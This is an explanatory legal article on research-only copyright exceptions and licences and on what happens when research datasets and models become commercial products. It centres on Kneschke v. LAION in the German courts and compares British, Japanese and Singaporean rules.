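# Research-purpose permissions and what happens when research artifacts become commercial products

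## What a research-purpose permission is and how its purpose can change

A research-purpose permission is a legal exception, licence, contract or permit that allows an act only for research. For example, European copyright law lets universities copy works in bulk to analyse them by computer, and the EU's AI Act has an exception for models built solely for science. Companies grant these permissions too, as Meta did in 2023 when it released its language model LLaMA to researchers only. A research artifact is a lasting thing made under one of these permissions, such as a dataset, a trained model, a testing tool or a chemical sample. Many artifacts later end up in commercial products, and the rules differ a good deal on what should happen then.

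### Why research gets separate treatment

Legislators make these exceptions partly because researchers could not work if they had to ask everyone for consent. The EU's 2019 copyright directive gives this reasoning for text and data mining, the automated analysis of digital works to extract patterns, trends and correlations. A linguist counting word frequencies in a hundred thousand novels takes nothing that a reader would pay for, but the computer has to copy each novel to count the words. Without an exception, each copy may need the rightholder's permission. The directive's drafters found that universities were unsure how much mining they could lawfully do.

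Another argument is that research does less harm than business does with the same material. Desai and Riedl (2024), in *Between Copyright and Computer Science*, point out that an academic's work is in a sense finished once the paper is out and others have replicated the result. Nobody expects a financial return, and the model need not be released to millions of users, where bias or misuse would affect a large part of the population. This argument is reasonable, but it holds only while the model stays in the laboratory. The AI Act's exemption also rests on respect for the freedom of science and a wish not to impede research and development, grounds that Quintais (2025), in *What Is a ‘Research Organisation’ and Why It Matters*, traces to the Act's recitals.

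Companies and dataset makers have their own motive for using research-only licences, which let outsiders test and cite the work while the owner keeps the paying customers. Such terms are fairly common. According to Oxford Law Blogs (2025), 23% of supervised training datasets (collections prepared specifically to instruct a model) carry research or non-commercial licences.

### The four parts of a permission

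A research-purpose permission specifies who may do what with which material, and for how long. Drafters sometimes leave one of these terms vague, and disputes tend to start over that term.

Article 3 of the EU directive covers all four. It applies to research organisations and to cultural heritage institutions such as libraries and museums. A research organisation must have science, or teaching that involves science, as its primary goal, and must either be non-profit, reinvest all its profits in research or serve a public-interest mission that a member state recognises. These organisations may copy and extract material for text and data mining for scientific research if they have lawful access to it. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Copyright Directive* explains that lawful access includes subscriptions and content freely available online. The organisations may keep their copies, under appropriate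 security, for scientific research, including checking results. Article 4 is a general mining exception that companies can also use, and its wording on IPPT's *Article 4* page allows them to keep copies only for as long as the mining requires.

In Britain, section 29A of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* covers anyone with lawful access to a work, whatever kind of institution employs them, but they may copy the work only for computational analysis "for the sole purpose of research for a non-commercial purpose". The European test mostly applies the non-commercial requirement to the organisation rather than the activity. A university laboratory on contract to a manufacturer could therefore fail the British test while passing the institutional part of the European one.

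Private licences have the same parts, usually in fewer words. Microsoft's licence for MS-Celeb-1M, a large collection of face photographs, let people use and modify the images for non-commercial research but forbade them to pass on the dataset or anything derived from it.

### From source material to product

*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) divides the chain that leads to a generative AI product into eight stages, from the creation of a work to the alignment of a finished model. Five links matter for a change of purpose: source material, dataset, model weights, application and sale.

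*Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) explains the early links in the supply chain. A painting or a book becomes data when someone converts it into numbers, and a collection of such converted items is a dataset. In training, an algorithm runs through the dataset repeatedly and adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, until the model performs its task well. The weights are numbers, and a large model has billions of them. A developer then adds software and a user interface to make an application, and at some point a customer pays for it. One organisation may do all of this, or several organisations may each do a part without any contact with one another.

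The permission covers an act near the start of the chain that may be over in a week, but the artifact can last indefinitely. Researchers have good reason to keep it, because others cannot check a result without the data. Files are also easy to copy, so a published dataset soon exists in places its makers do not know about. A trained model does not need its dataset to run, so the weights will work exactly as before even if a laboratory erases every photograph it collected.

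Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, measured how much two datasets were used after being withdrawn. The makers of MS-Celeb-1M and of DukeMTMC, a video dataset for tracking people across several cameras, withdrew them in April 2019. The researchers read a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cite the datasets. In papers published in 2020, they found 54 uses of MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives and 73 of DukeMTMC or its derivatives. They also found 20 online repositories that still offered models trained on MS-Celeb-1M. These counts are lower bounds, because the researchers could not find every derivative and looked mainly at published research, where use is easiest to see.

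### Five responses to a change of purpose

Suppose a university laboratory copies four million street photographs from open websites and marks the potholes in them. Many of the photographs belong to professional photographers, and some show recognisable passers-by. The laboratory trains a model to recognise damaged road surfaces and publishes the dataset and the model's weights. Two years later, some of the laboratory's members start a spin-out company, build the weights into an inspection service and sell it to city councils.

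A court can judge the copying once, as of the day it took place. The Hamburg Regional Court did this in a case against LAION, a German non-profit that builds image datasets. Quintais reports that the court held that later use by commercial companies was irrelevant to whether LAION's own research was non-commercial. On this approach, the pothole laboratory is safe if it qualified as a research organisation when it made the copies. The spin-out needs its own legal basis for any photographs it copies, but it may not copy any if it takes only the weights. This approach gives scientists certainty, since they can't foresee what others will do with a published file, but it disadvantages photographers. In the EU, a rightholder can make a rights reservation, a statement that its works may not be mined, which binds commercial miners but not research organisations. A photographer who has refused commercial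 mining can therefore still find the results of mining in a commercial service.

Legislators can instead attach a lasting limit to the copy, as the British Parliament did. Under section 29A, copyright is infringed if the holder of a lawfully made copy transfers it to anyone else, or uses it for any purpose other than the permitted research, without the copyright owner's authorisation. If the holder sells the copy or offers it for sale, the law treats it as an infringing copy for that dealing. The pothole laboratory would break this rule on the day it published the photographs, well before the spin-out existed, even if every reader were another university. It is much less clear whether the rule covers the weights. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* guidance tells staff never to share the mined copies but says that they can normally publish their code and findings, such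 as frequency data. The effect of a limit of this kind therefore depends mostly on whether a trained model is more like a copy or more like a finding.

A drafter can avoid that question by placing the limit directly on the model. *Towards Standardization of Data Licenses* (2019) proposed the Montreal Data License, which lets a dataset's owner set separate terms for models trained on it. In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) want legislation that restricts training, using or transferring a model to the purposes for which its training data were collected. Their example is a hospital model that predicts psychiatric illness from voice recordings and later passes to an insurer. They argue that data protection law does not prevent the transfer if both the recordings and the weights are anonymous.

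The AI Act's research exemption ends when a product reaches the market. The Act does not apply to models and systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development, nor to research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. Quintais notes that a model first developed for science can lose the exemption when somebody later makes it available on the market, which the Act defines as supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. The pothole laboratory could train its model under the exemption. Duties would begin with the company's service, and their number would depend on the Act's risk categories. The laboratory's earlier work would not become unlawful. The boundary is not always clear, however. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) warns researchers that a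 public demonstration on a laboratory's website can itself count as an AI system.

A rule can also require a new authorisation before the purpose changes. How well this works depends largely on how many people have to agree. The spin-out would need only one permission if a single mapping firm owned all four million photographs, but if forty thousand photographers owned them, it would have to ask each one, the same obstacle that justified the research exception. The number of owners can also grow when one artifact is built from others. *Assessing the Reusability of Public Speech Resources for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) examines Central Kurdish speech models that inherit a non-commercial restriction from their starting weights and a ban on derivatives from the audiobooks used to train them. The models' makers cannot relax either term on their own, though they could ask the audiobooks' owners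 to allow corrected versions for non-commercial research.

If the material is personal data, the organisation that holds it may have to do the check. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) uses the term "purpose drift" for the reuse of patient data beyond what patients could reasonably expect, and says that the hospital must make sure any secondary use is lawful and compatible with the original purpose. The pothole laboratory would have to do a similar check on its data about passers-by, on behalf of its own former colleagues.

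Finally, an authority can order the laboratory and the spin-out to erase the photographs afterwards and, if the order is broad enough, the weights. This is the only response that removes the artifact itself, but it reaches only the copies whose holders the authority can identify. *HABIT* (2026), which presents a dataset of people interacting with robots, acknowledges this limit. If a participant withdraws after publication, the makers remove that person's recordings from every site they control within fourteen business days, but their consent form warns that nobody can recall copies others have already downloaded. The task is larger for a popular dataset. *Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) traced ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of labelled images, to 243 models and through them to 1,709 applications.

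A law can combine these responses. Section 29A sets a lasting limit but also allows for a new authorisation. The Hamburg court read Article 3 of the EU directive as a test of the original act, but even Article 3 lets the laboratory keep its copies only for research.

### Three changes that people confuse

The phrase "research data ended up in a product" can describe three quite different histories.

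In one, the same organization changes its aim. OpenAI is the best-known case. Desai and Riedl recount how it began as a non-profit research group and trained its first GPT model on roughly 7,000 books, work that a university could have done. The next models needed far more data and computing power. OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit, took $1 billion from Microsoft and soon afterwards announced that it would seek to license its technology. By the summer of 2024 its annualized revenue was $3.4 billion. Desai and Riedl remark that the research question hardly changed during this time, and this makes such cases hard for any rule that depends on purpose. The funding and legal structure changed in steps, so a lawyer could plausibly choose any of several dates as the day research became business.

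An outside company can also commercialise an artifact that researchers published in good faith. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) describes DataComp CommonPool, a list of links to 12.8 billion web images with captions. Its makers say that they intend it for academic research and do not condone its use to train deployed models, but they released it under a licence that permits commercial use. Users had downloaded the DataComp datasets 2.2 million times by the time the paper was written. A company that trains a product on CommonPool goes against its makers' wishes without breaking their licence. Whether any company has done so is unclear, since developers seldom disclose their training data, but several trained products on LAION-5B, a similar earlier dataset. Because CommonPool doesn't contain the images themselves, each user has to download them, and the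 makers' research permission does not cover that copying.

The remaining possibility is that the research claim was false from the start, because a company wanted a dataset for a product and had a friendly institute collect it. Critics call this data laundering, though they often misapply the term to ordinary outside uptake as well. The distinction matters legally because, if the claim was false, the permission never applied and the original copying was unlawful, even if a court considers only the purpose at the time of copying. A false claim is difficult to prove, because all three histories look alike from outside, each starting with a non-profit and ending with a product. Industry funding is weak evidence of one. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier describe companies that fund public research in order to commercialise the results, but the scientists involved may have done exactly the research they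 described.

The pothole spin-out is harder to classify than the other cases. It is legally an outside company, but the people who run it built the dataset. If they planned the company before they copied the first photograph, a court might doubt that research was ever the purpose. That plan could be decisive under the British test, which depends on the sole purpose of the copying. The EU directive relies more on structure than on motive. A body does not qualify as a research organisation if a company with decisive influence over it, for instance as a shareholder, can get preferential access to the results. A court can check this against contracts and share registers. However, this test does not cover a sponsor that has no such influence and downloads the dataset when it is released to everyone.

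## The LAION image dataset and Europe's exception for research data mining

The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION over a photograph that the association downloaded in 2021 while building LAION-5B, a dataset of nearly six billion captioned images. Companies have since trained commercial image generators on LAION's datasets. The case is therefore the main European test of how far the research exception extends when a dataset made for research is used to build products. Two Hamburg courts have ruled for LAION, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard Kneschke's further appeal in September 2026.

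### The research exception and the general exception

Germany implemented the 2019 copyright directive's research exception (Article 3) in section 60d of its Copyright Act, and the general exception (Article 4) in section 44b. Both sections require lawful access to the work. The Hamburg Regional Court interpreted this to mean that a data miner has lawful access to the preview picture on a photo agency's website, but not to the full-size file that the agency releases only to paying customers (judgment translated and discussed by Paulina Jo Pesch in the German law journal LTZ, 2025).

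Section 60d adopts the directive's alternative tests for research organisations. The test that mattered for LAION was whether it pursued non-commercial purposes. The section also covers individual researchers with non-commercial purposes, whom the directive does not mention. Institutions and individuals with such purposes may share their copies with a defined group of colleagues on a joint project, but may not put them on the open web.

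Rightholders can reserve their works only against mining under Article 4. The directive's drafters wanted publishers to remain able to sell mining licences to companies, and nobody will pay for a licence to do what the law already allows. They saw less need for protection against scientists. In the preamble they wrote that any harm from the research exception would be minimal, because only research bodies can use it, and that member states should therefore not provide compensation. Under Article 7, a contract term that takes away the research exception is unenforceable, so a journal publisher cannot use a subscription contract to stop a university from mining its journals for research. The estimate of minimal harm is convincing for a linguist who counts words, but less so if companies can build products from whatever the research bodies publish. Much of the argument over LAION is about this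 possibility.

A reservation binds anyone who has to rely on Article 4, including scientists who work for a company, though lawyers often say loosely that it binds only commercial miners. A research organisation can choose between Articles 3 and 4, so it may ignore a reservation as long as it stays within Article 3.

For works available online, a reservation counts only if it is machine-readable. Many publishers use a robots.txt file, a short text file that lists the parts of a website automated programs should not access. The German magazine *Der Spiegel*'s file excludes the crawlers of several AI companies by name. The newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* uses a standard designed for this purpose, which puts a marker for reserved mining rights into a page's source code. Pesch doubts the whole idea of a reservation. She argues in LTZ that mining only extracts information, which copyright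 does not protect, so the reservation gives publishers control over something the law otherwise leaves free.

### How LAION built the dataset

LAION says it aims to "democratise" machine learning research by giving datasets away. For LAION-5B, it started from Common Crawl, a web archive that another non-profit compiles monthly and that AI companies also use. The archive contains the addresses of images and their alternative text, the short descriptions that website owners write for visitors who cannot see the pictures.

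In the second half of 2021, LAION extracted these addresses and downloaded the images. It then compared each image with its description using CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture and a piece of text match, and discarded the pairs that matched poorly. For each remaining pair, it recorded the image's address, the description and some further data in a table of 5.85 billion rows, which it published free of charge.

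Most of this material came from ordinary commercial and social websites. Knowing Machines' *Models All the Way*, an online investigation of the dataset, counted nearly 155 million image-text pairs from the picture-sharing site Pinterest, 140 million from the e-commerce platform Shopify and 72 million from the presentation-hosting site SlidePlayer. These sites host many images in a form that suits LAION's filtering. The people who wrote the descriptions were mostly trying to sell something or to appear in search results.

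Like CommonPool, LAION-5B contains links rather than images, so anyone who trains a model on it has to make new copies of the images. Pesch lists further copying that may follow, such as when the model stores recognisable training images or reproduces them in its output. LAION's legal position depends on its own downloads in 2021, not on these later copies.

One of those downloads was a watermarked preview of Kneschke's photograph from a stock photo agency's website. Since at least January 2021, the agency's terms had forbidden visitors to use "automated programs, applets, bots or the like" on the site for any purpose. Kneschke asked for an injunction against copying his photograph for AI training datasets. LAION said its software had deleted the image after the comparison, but Kneschke disputed this.

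### The Regional Court's judgment of September 2024

Nobody denied that LAION had copied the photograph without permission, so the Hamburg Regional Court had to decide whether an exception covered the copy. It quickly rejected the exception for temporary copies. LAION had deliberately downloaded the images to analyse them and had programmed their deletion itself, whereas a browser's cache deletes its copies automatically as part of showing a page.

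The court then asked whether the download served text and data mining. It easily concluded that the comparison step counted as mining, because software that checks whether a picture fits its description is looking for a correlation, and the German definition of mining mentions correlations. Kneschke, supported by some legal scholars, wanted the court to exclude AI training from the exception. They argued that mining extracts information hidden in data, whereas developers of generative AI want the creative content itself and use it to make competing works.

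The judges answered that this argument treats three activities as one: creating a dataset, training a neural network with it, and using the trained network to make new images. Only the creation of the dataset was in dispute. They accepted that the makers of a dataset may already have image generation in mind, but said that nobody can tell at that point how successful the training will be or what the finished model will produce. A general hope of generating content later was therefore too uncertain a criterion for judging the copying. They added that people can use the results of almost any mining to train a model, so if the possibility of later competition were enough to make the copying unlawful, the exception would cover nothing.

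This reasoning is sound, but it concerned section 44b, and the court did not decide the case on that section. The court thought the agency's reservation was probably valid even though the agency had written it in ordinary language. The judges pointed out that modern software can interpret a sentence, and they thought it would be inconsistent to let developers build ever better text-reading models under the exception while excusing them from using such models to read reservations. If that view was right, LAION could not rely on the general exception and needed the one for research.

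Section 60d requires scientific research, which the court described as the methodical and systematic pursuit of new knowledge. The court held that creating the dataset qualified, even though a table of links and descriptions is hardly new knowledge in itself. Research includes preparatory steps that aim at later findings, it reasoned, and scientists in many fields have to collect data before they can draw conclusions. The court inferred this aim from LAION's free publication of the dataset, which made it available to researchers working on neural networks. It did not matter whether LAION also developed its own models.

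Kneschke objected that companies also used the dataset. The court called this "irrelevant" and gave two reasons. When considering whether LAION's work was research, it said that companies also do research, even though section 60d gives them no privilege. When considering whether LAION's purpose was non-commercial, it looked at what LAION itself had done. LAION had given the dataset away, and there was no sign that it had built the dataset to develop its own paid service. Some members worked at AI companies, but the court did not attribute those companies' business to LAION.

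The first reason is the weaker of the two. The court relied mainly on one fact, free publication, as evidence both that LAION was pursuing research and that its purpose was non-commercial. On this approach, almost any non-profit that releases a dataset for free would satisfy both conditions, even one with no scientific question in view. The directive does not define scientific research. The European Commission proposed a definition in 2025, but for data protection law.

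### Decisive influence and preferential access

The exception has one safeguard against research bodies that work for a particular company. It excludes a body if a partner company has both decisive influence over it and preferential access to its results. Under section 60d, the same company must meet both conditions, and the person who sues has to prove that it does.

Kneschke pointed to a company that employed one of LAION's co-founders as head of machine learning operations and another LAION member as a research scientist. He said the company had also financed the dataset. The court replied that the two members' jobs did not prove that the company controlled LAION's research. Kneschke also had not claimed that the company received the dataset before anyone else.

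He also produced a 2021 chat in which a LAION co-founder appeared to offer a different company early access to a smaller version of the dataset for $5,000. LAION did not dispute that the chat was real. The court left open what the chat meant, whether the early access took place, and whether an offer alone could count as preferential access. It did not need to decide these questions because it saw no sign that the company that paid had decisive influence on LAION, whose staff connections were with other companies.

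Kneschke had some evidence of influence by one company and some evidence of early access by another, but the two could not be combined to disqualify LAION. This follows from the wording of the law, and it has a sensible purpose. Universities take money from many companies and employ people with second jobs, so few laboratories would be safe if a judge could disqualify them by combining their ties to several harmless sponsors. But it also means that a sponsor can buy early access without the organisation losing the exception, provided the sponsor stays out of the organisation's decisions.

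### The appeal ruling of December 2025

The Hamburg Higher Regional Court (Hanseatisches Oberlandesgericht) dismissed Kneschke's appeal on 10 December 2025. According to its press release *KI und Urheberrecht* (2025), LAION could rely on both the research exception and the general exception in section 44b. The lower court had left open whether the general exception applied.

The difference lay in the reservation, which the appeal judges held was not machine-readable, although they agreed that Kneschke could rely on his agency's statement. They judged this by the technology of late 2021, when LAION made the copy. Kneschke argued that tools such as ChatGPT can read a website's terms, but these became widely available only later. *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*, an analysis by the law firm Bird & Bird, explains that both sides bear part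 of the burden of proof. The miner has to show that there was no reservation, but if there was one, the rightholder has to show that a machine could read it at the time. Kneschke also argued that someone could easily have programmed a suitable tool in 2021, but he raised the point too late for the court to consider it.

This finding makes LAION's research status less important than it seemed in 2024. If the ruling stands, a company could lawfully have copied the same photograph itself for the same comparison. Research status will matter more for newer datasets, because the court left room for ordinary language to count as machine-readable once software can interpret it reliably, and current language models arguably can. As more reservations become effective, companies will be able to copy fewer works under Article 4 and will benefit more from a research organisation's freedom to ignore reservations.

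The judges reached the lower court's result on the research exception with a somewhat better argument. They called the creation of the dataset a methodical and verifiable procedure aimed at later knowledge, and classed it as applied research. Bird & Bird report that the court gave weight to LAION's new method of filtering with CLIP and did not regard the work as mere technical preparation for others. Under this reasoning, a body that simply collected files in bulk for someone else, without any method worth studying, would find it harder to qualify. Commercial use again made no difference. According to a Federal Court of Justice summary, given in English in CEPIC's *German Federal Court to Hear Landmark AI Training Copyright Case* (2026), LAION makes its results available as open source to everyone, including commercial providers. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *Robert Kneschke v. LAION e.V.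 (Higher Regional Court Hamburg)*, describes the resulting research exception as "broad and unrestricted".

The appeal court also said more about money and staff. It held that:

- donations and outside funding do not by themselves make an organisation commercial;
- a company that supplies computing power, or pays $5,000 for access to data, does not thereby control the research agenda;
- members may work for companies such as Google or Stability AI, as long as they do not run the association on their employer's behalf.

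These findings are reasonable on the evidence in the case, but supplying computing power may give a company much more influence than a $5,000 payment, which would hardly affect anyone's research programme. Computing power can be the largest cost of a machine learning project, and a group that depends on one supplier for all of it may find it difficult to choose a project that the supplier dislikes. The court did not rule out that such dependence could amount to decisive influence, but Kneschke had not proved it in this case.

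Finally, the court applied the three-step test, a general limit on copyright exceptions in EU law. An exception may apply only in certain special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the rightholder's legitimate interests. The court found that an internal comparison of images and descriptions does not compete with the sale of photographs, and that the abstract risk of competition from future models did not change this. In weighing Kneschke's interests, it relied partly on the fact that he could have made an effective reservation. That argument works for the general exception but cannot justify the research exception, which applies regardless of any reservation.

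Commentators disagree about how much the ruling decided. Bird & Bird read it as confirming that the general exception, section 44b, extends to training generative models. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI and Copyright* (2025), says the exception covers creating datasets but not training on them. CMS's *Vervielfältigung eines Fotos für Erstellung eines KI-Trainingsdatensatzes zulässig* reports that comparing the image and text was already mining, however the later training is judged. The Federal Court's summary supports this narrower reading, since it describes the status of later training as irrelevant to the appeal judges' reasoning. In a case that the music rights society GEMA brought against OpenAI, a Munich court held that section 44b covers the copying needed to assemble training data but not the training of the model, according to Gesetze Bayern (2025). An appeal is pending.

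### The cases in Karlsruhe and Luxembourg

The Federal Court of Justice in Karlsruhe heard Kneschke's further appeal, case I ZR 281/25, on 3 September 2026. According to the AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute's *Datensatz für KI-Training*, the presiding judge, Thomas Koch, confirmed that the download was an act of copying. He stressed that the case concerned only the dataset, and that it did not matter whether anyone later trained a model on it. Kneschke's lawyer made a new argument that LAION had not mined data, because mining means evaluating large amounts of data and LAION's software compared one picture with one description at a time. LAION's lawyer called that comparison a model example of mining.

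The objection is not very persuasive. The directive covers any automated analytical technique, without a minimum quantity, and the German law expressly includes the analysis of a single work. But the German sections implement an EU directive, and Koch explained that the Federal Court must refer open questions about the directive to the EU's Court of Justice. A few days later, Preiss's *Laion case could steer EU AI copyright reform* (2026) reported that the judges were "poised" to refer questions on mining, machine-readable reservations and the research exception. Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026), an article on a small news site, gives 17 December 2026 as the date of the decision. If the court refers the case, a final judgment will probably take more than another year.

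The Luxembourg court already has one case about generative AI before it. The Hungarian press publisher Like Company sued Google because the Gemini chatbot answered users' questions with material from its news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar delivered his opinion on 3 November 2026. Advocates General advise the court before it decides, but the judges can disagree. The opinion mainly concerns a chatbot that looks up web pages and writes its answer from them. According to *Urteil zu KI-Chatbots in Europa* (Schurter, 2026), Szpunar concludes that Gemini and similar chatbots may break the law when they do this.

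The Hungarian court also asked about training language models. Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, considers these questions inadmissible because they are hypothetical, as nothing supports the assumption that Google trained Gemini on Like Company's articles. He discusses them anyway to help the court. In his view, training involves copying protected works, but the three-step test gives no reason to read the mining exception more narrowly for training, because it neither conflicts with the normal exploitation of the works nor unreasonably harms rightholders. *EuGH-Generalanwalt* (2026), a report on the German technology site dasTECHNO, summarises his opinion as mostly permitting AI training.

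Szpunar warns that on hypothetical matters he sometimes gives "a provisional view only" and may refine it in later cases. All his views on training concern hypothetical matters, so it is safest to treat them all as provisional. The warning does not cover his conclusions on chatbot answers, because they concern the questions the Hungarian court has to resolve.

The opinion deals with Article 4, but it also matters for research because the same definition of mining applies to both exceptions. If training counts as mining, a university could rely on Article 3 to train a model on works whose owners have reserved their rights against companies. If the Munich court's view prevails, the university could build the dataset but would need another legal basis to train a model on it.

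### The charge of data laundering

Andy Baio, an American writer and technologist, made the charge of data laundering on his website Waxy in the autumn of 2022, two years before the first Hamburg judgment. In a passage reproduced in Nieman Lab's *What We're Reading* (2022), he wrote that companies which leave data collection and model training to non-commercial bodies can "avoid accountability and potential legal liability". He said it was unclear whether training on protected works infringed copyright, but that infringement would be harder to argue if the data collection and training took place in a non-commercial setting.

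One of his examples was Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. Researchers at a Munich university and the company Runway developed it with LAION's data. Stability AI, a London company, provided the computing power and then sold access to the model through its own service. Another example was Meta's Make-A-Video, which generates short videos from text. In *Exploring 10m scraped Shutterstock videos*, the software developer Willison (2022) describes a search engine he built for the ten million clips in WebVid-10M, one of the system's training datasets. The clips were previews from Shutterstock, which sells stock footage. Academics at the University of Oxford had assembled the dataset, so Meta did not have to scrape the clips itself.

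The two examples support different parts of the charge. WebVid-10M shows that a large company took advantage of academic data collection, but Meta presented Make-A-Video as research and did not sell it. Stable Diffusion did become a product, and the same company supplied computing power, employed LAION members and sold the service. Neither example shows that the academic work was a pretence. The researchers published their methods and data, and many other scientists used them.

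How much protection a company gains in Europe depends on what the non-commercial body does for it. LAION's exception covers LAION's own copies. A company that trains on LAION-5B has to download the images itself, and because it is not a research organisation, it must rely on Article 4 and respect any effective reservation. In this respect, the Hamburg courts' separation of dataset, training and use limits laundering, because the research permission does not extend to companies that use the list of links. The dataset saves the company the work of searching and filtering, which copyright does not reserve to anyone.

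Baio's point is much stronger when the non-commercial body also trains the model, because the company then receives only the weights and may never have to copy a photograph. Suppose a university trains an image generator under Article 3 on ten million pictures whose owners have all made effective reservations, and then gives the weights to a company. The company could not have trained the model on these pictures itself, but it can now sell what the model produces. The photographers would have to argue that the weights contain copies of their work. Pesch accepts this argument for images that a model has memorised almost completely, but researchers have found such memorisation only for some training images, and most of the photographers could not show it.

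The Regional Court answered the charge by saying that nobody can foresee future uses when a dataset is made. This is partly true. LAION's members could not have known in 2021 which companies would succeed or what the models would be able to draw. But photographers' fear of cheap competition does not depend on which company it comes from, and LAION's members could well have known that companies would use a free dataset of captioned images to train image generators. The court itself acknowledged that this may have been the aim.

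The argument that scientists need legal certainty on the day of the download is stronger. But it does not justify ignoring agreements that already exist on that day. If a company has promised to pay for a dataset and plans to train a product on it, the parties know this and can put it before a judge, who could take the agreement into account without having to predict anything.

The bar on decisive influence and preferential access is aimed at agreements of this kind, but it rules out few of them. A company could pay the whole cost of a dataset and choose its subject matter, and the organisation would still keep its privilege if it released the dataset to everybody at the same time, because the company would have no preferential access. This outcome has some merit, since competitors and other scientists also get the dataset and the sponsor gains no exclusive advantage. It does not help the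 rightholders, however, because their interest is in whether companies use their works at all, not in how many companies get the dataset.

A sponsor's influence is also hard to prove, because outsiders rarely see the contracts, board minutes and internal plans that would show whether it directs an organisation's research. Kneschke relied on job titles and an old chat. If the Federal Court refers the research exception to the Court of Justice, that court could decide whether control over essential computing power counts as decisive influence, and how much evidence a claimant must present before the organisation has to disclose its agreements.

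## Britain, Japan and Singapore: limits on putting a research copy to another use

The Hamburg courts judged LAION's copying by its purpose at the time of the download. The laws of Britain, Japan and Singapore also limit what people may do with the copy afterwards. The British exception covers only non-commercial research, while companies can use the Japanese and Singaporean ones. Under all three, someone who copies a work for analysis can infringe copyright by later using that copy for something else. How far this restricts products depends largely on whether a model trained on a copy is itself a copy. Courts in London and Munich gave different answers a week apart in November 2025.

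### Section 29A in Britain

Britain's Section 29A, in force since 2014, forbids anyone who makes a copy for non-commercial analysis from transferring it or using it for another purpose without the copyright owner's consent. The University of Sheffield tells its staff that the section does not cover mining intended to make a profit, directly or indirectly.

The ban on transfers is stricter than anything in the German law. It has no exception for a partner at another university or for a referee who wants to check a result. A British team can send its code to a second laboratory, but that laboratory must make its own copies and needs lawful access to every work it copies.

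Under the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*, if selling a research copy infringes copyright, it counts as an infringing copy for all later purposes. A company that buys a research dataset and resells it therefore cannot rely on a university having made it lawfully. However, copyright owners cannot enforce a contract term that forbids making the research copy.

The section contains no rule about the results of the analysis. Mills & Reeve's *June copyright changes*, a law firm's note from 2014, suggested that researchers might be able to use their results commercially. It added that government guidance asked them to be "scrupulous" about whether their original purpose was solely non-commercial. On this reading, a scientist who finds something useful by accident may sell it, but one who made the copies in order to find something to sell broke the law by making them.

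### Japan's test of enjoyment

Japan added Article 30-4 to its Copyright Act in 2018. It lets people use a work as long as they don't aim to enjoy what the work expresses or to let anyone else enjoy it. *The Flexible Copyright Exception for ‘Non-Enjoyment’ Purposes* explains that this allows text and data mining by any means, including for commercial purposes. WIPR's *Is Japan Still A Machine Learning Paradise* applies Article 30-4 to the learning phase of generative AI, in which developers collect, prepare and use training data, and treats generating output as a separate matter.

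The test is based on the idea that authors earn money from people who read, watch or listen to their work, so analysis such as the linguist's word counts does not reduce their income, even if the analyst makes a profit. However, the article does not apply where a use would unreasonably harm the copyright owner's interests.

If someone uses copies made under Article 30-4 to let people enjoy the works, Article 49 treats this as a new reproduction, which needs its own permission or exception. A company that copies a hundred thousand novels to train a translation program may sell the program, but if it puts the novels on a website for customers to read, it is in the same position as any other unlicensed publisher. The pothole laboratory could probably give its photographs to the spin-out for further training, because the spin-out would also only analyse them.

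The test is harder to apply to generative models, because people enjoy their output. A developer who trains a model specifically to reproduce one illustrator's drawings is arguably copying the drawings for others to enjoy, even if nobody ever looks at the training files.

### Singapore's exception for computational data analysis

Singapore's 1987 copyright act excluded industrial research or research by businesses from its research exception, according to a report by the Singapore Academy of Law (2026), a body that promotes legal research and practice. The legislature repealed that exclusion in 1998 to allow fair commercial research. The Copyright Act 2021 then added an exception for "computational data analysis", which includes using a program to extract and analyse information from a work, and using the work as an example to improve a program, such as training software to recognise images.

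Singapore's section 244, as reproduced in LawPlayer's *Copying or communicating for computational data analysis*, requires a person to make the copy for such analysis, or to prepare for it, and to use it for nothing else. The person may supply the copy to others only to let them verify the results or take part in collaborative research or study related to the analysis. Singapore therefore allows the checking that the British section makes difficult, but publishing a dataset for anyone to use in any product would still go beyond these limits.

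The person also needs lawful access to the material, which someone who bypasses a paywall does not have. The source must not be an infringing copy, though there are exceptions, such as when the person did not know it was infringing.

In Britain, using a research copy for another purpose is itself an infringement, and in Japan it counts as a new reproduction. Singapore instead permits the original copying on condition that the copy is not used for anything else. The Singapore Academy of Law points out that breaking a condition gives the copyright owner no separate claim, and that the forbidden use may not be an infringement, because the owner has to show an act reserved by copyright, such as copying. The owner would therefore probably have to argue that the original copying lost its permission when the company misused the copy. The outcome may be severe for a company that copied millions of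 works, but it is less certain than under the British wording.

The academy recommended two changes in January 2026, one of which concerns companies that hire a specialist contractor to do their analysis. Section 244 does not clearly allow a company to send its copies to the contractor, who is not verifying the company's results and not clearly collaborating in research. The company can let the contractor work with the copies on its own servers, but the academy would prefer the law to permit the transfer. This change is sensible because the contractor would use the copies for the same analysis as the company.

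The academy's other proposal, which would favour copyright owners, would have the act state expressly that access in breach of a contract is not lawful access, unless the breached term is void. An illustration in section 244 already describes someone who breaches a database's terms of use as lacking lawful access. The academy doubts that this has much force, since illustrations in Singapore statutes do not bind the courts and a breach of contract is not unlawful in the ordinary sense. Any term that excludes or restricts computational data analysis is already void, so a website could not use the proposed rule simply to ban AI training. The academy admits that it can be hard to tell a valid limit on access from a void limit on analysis.

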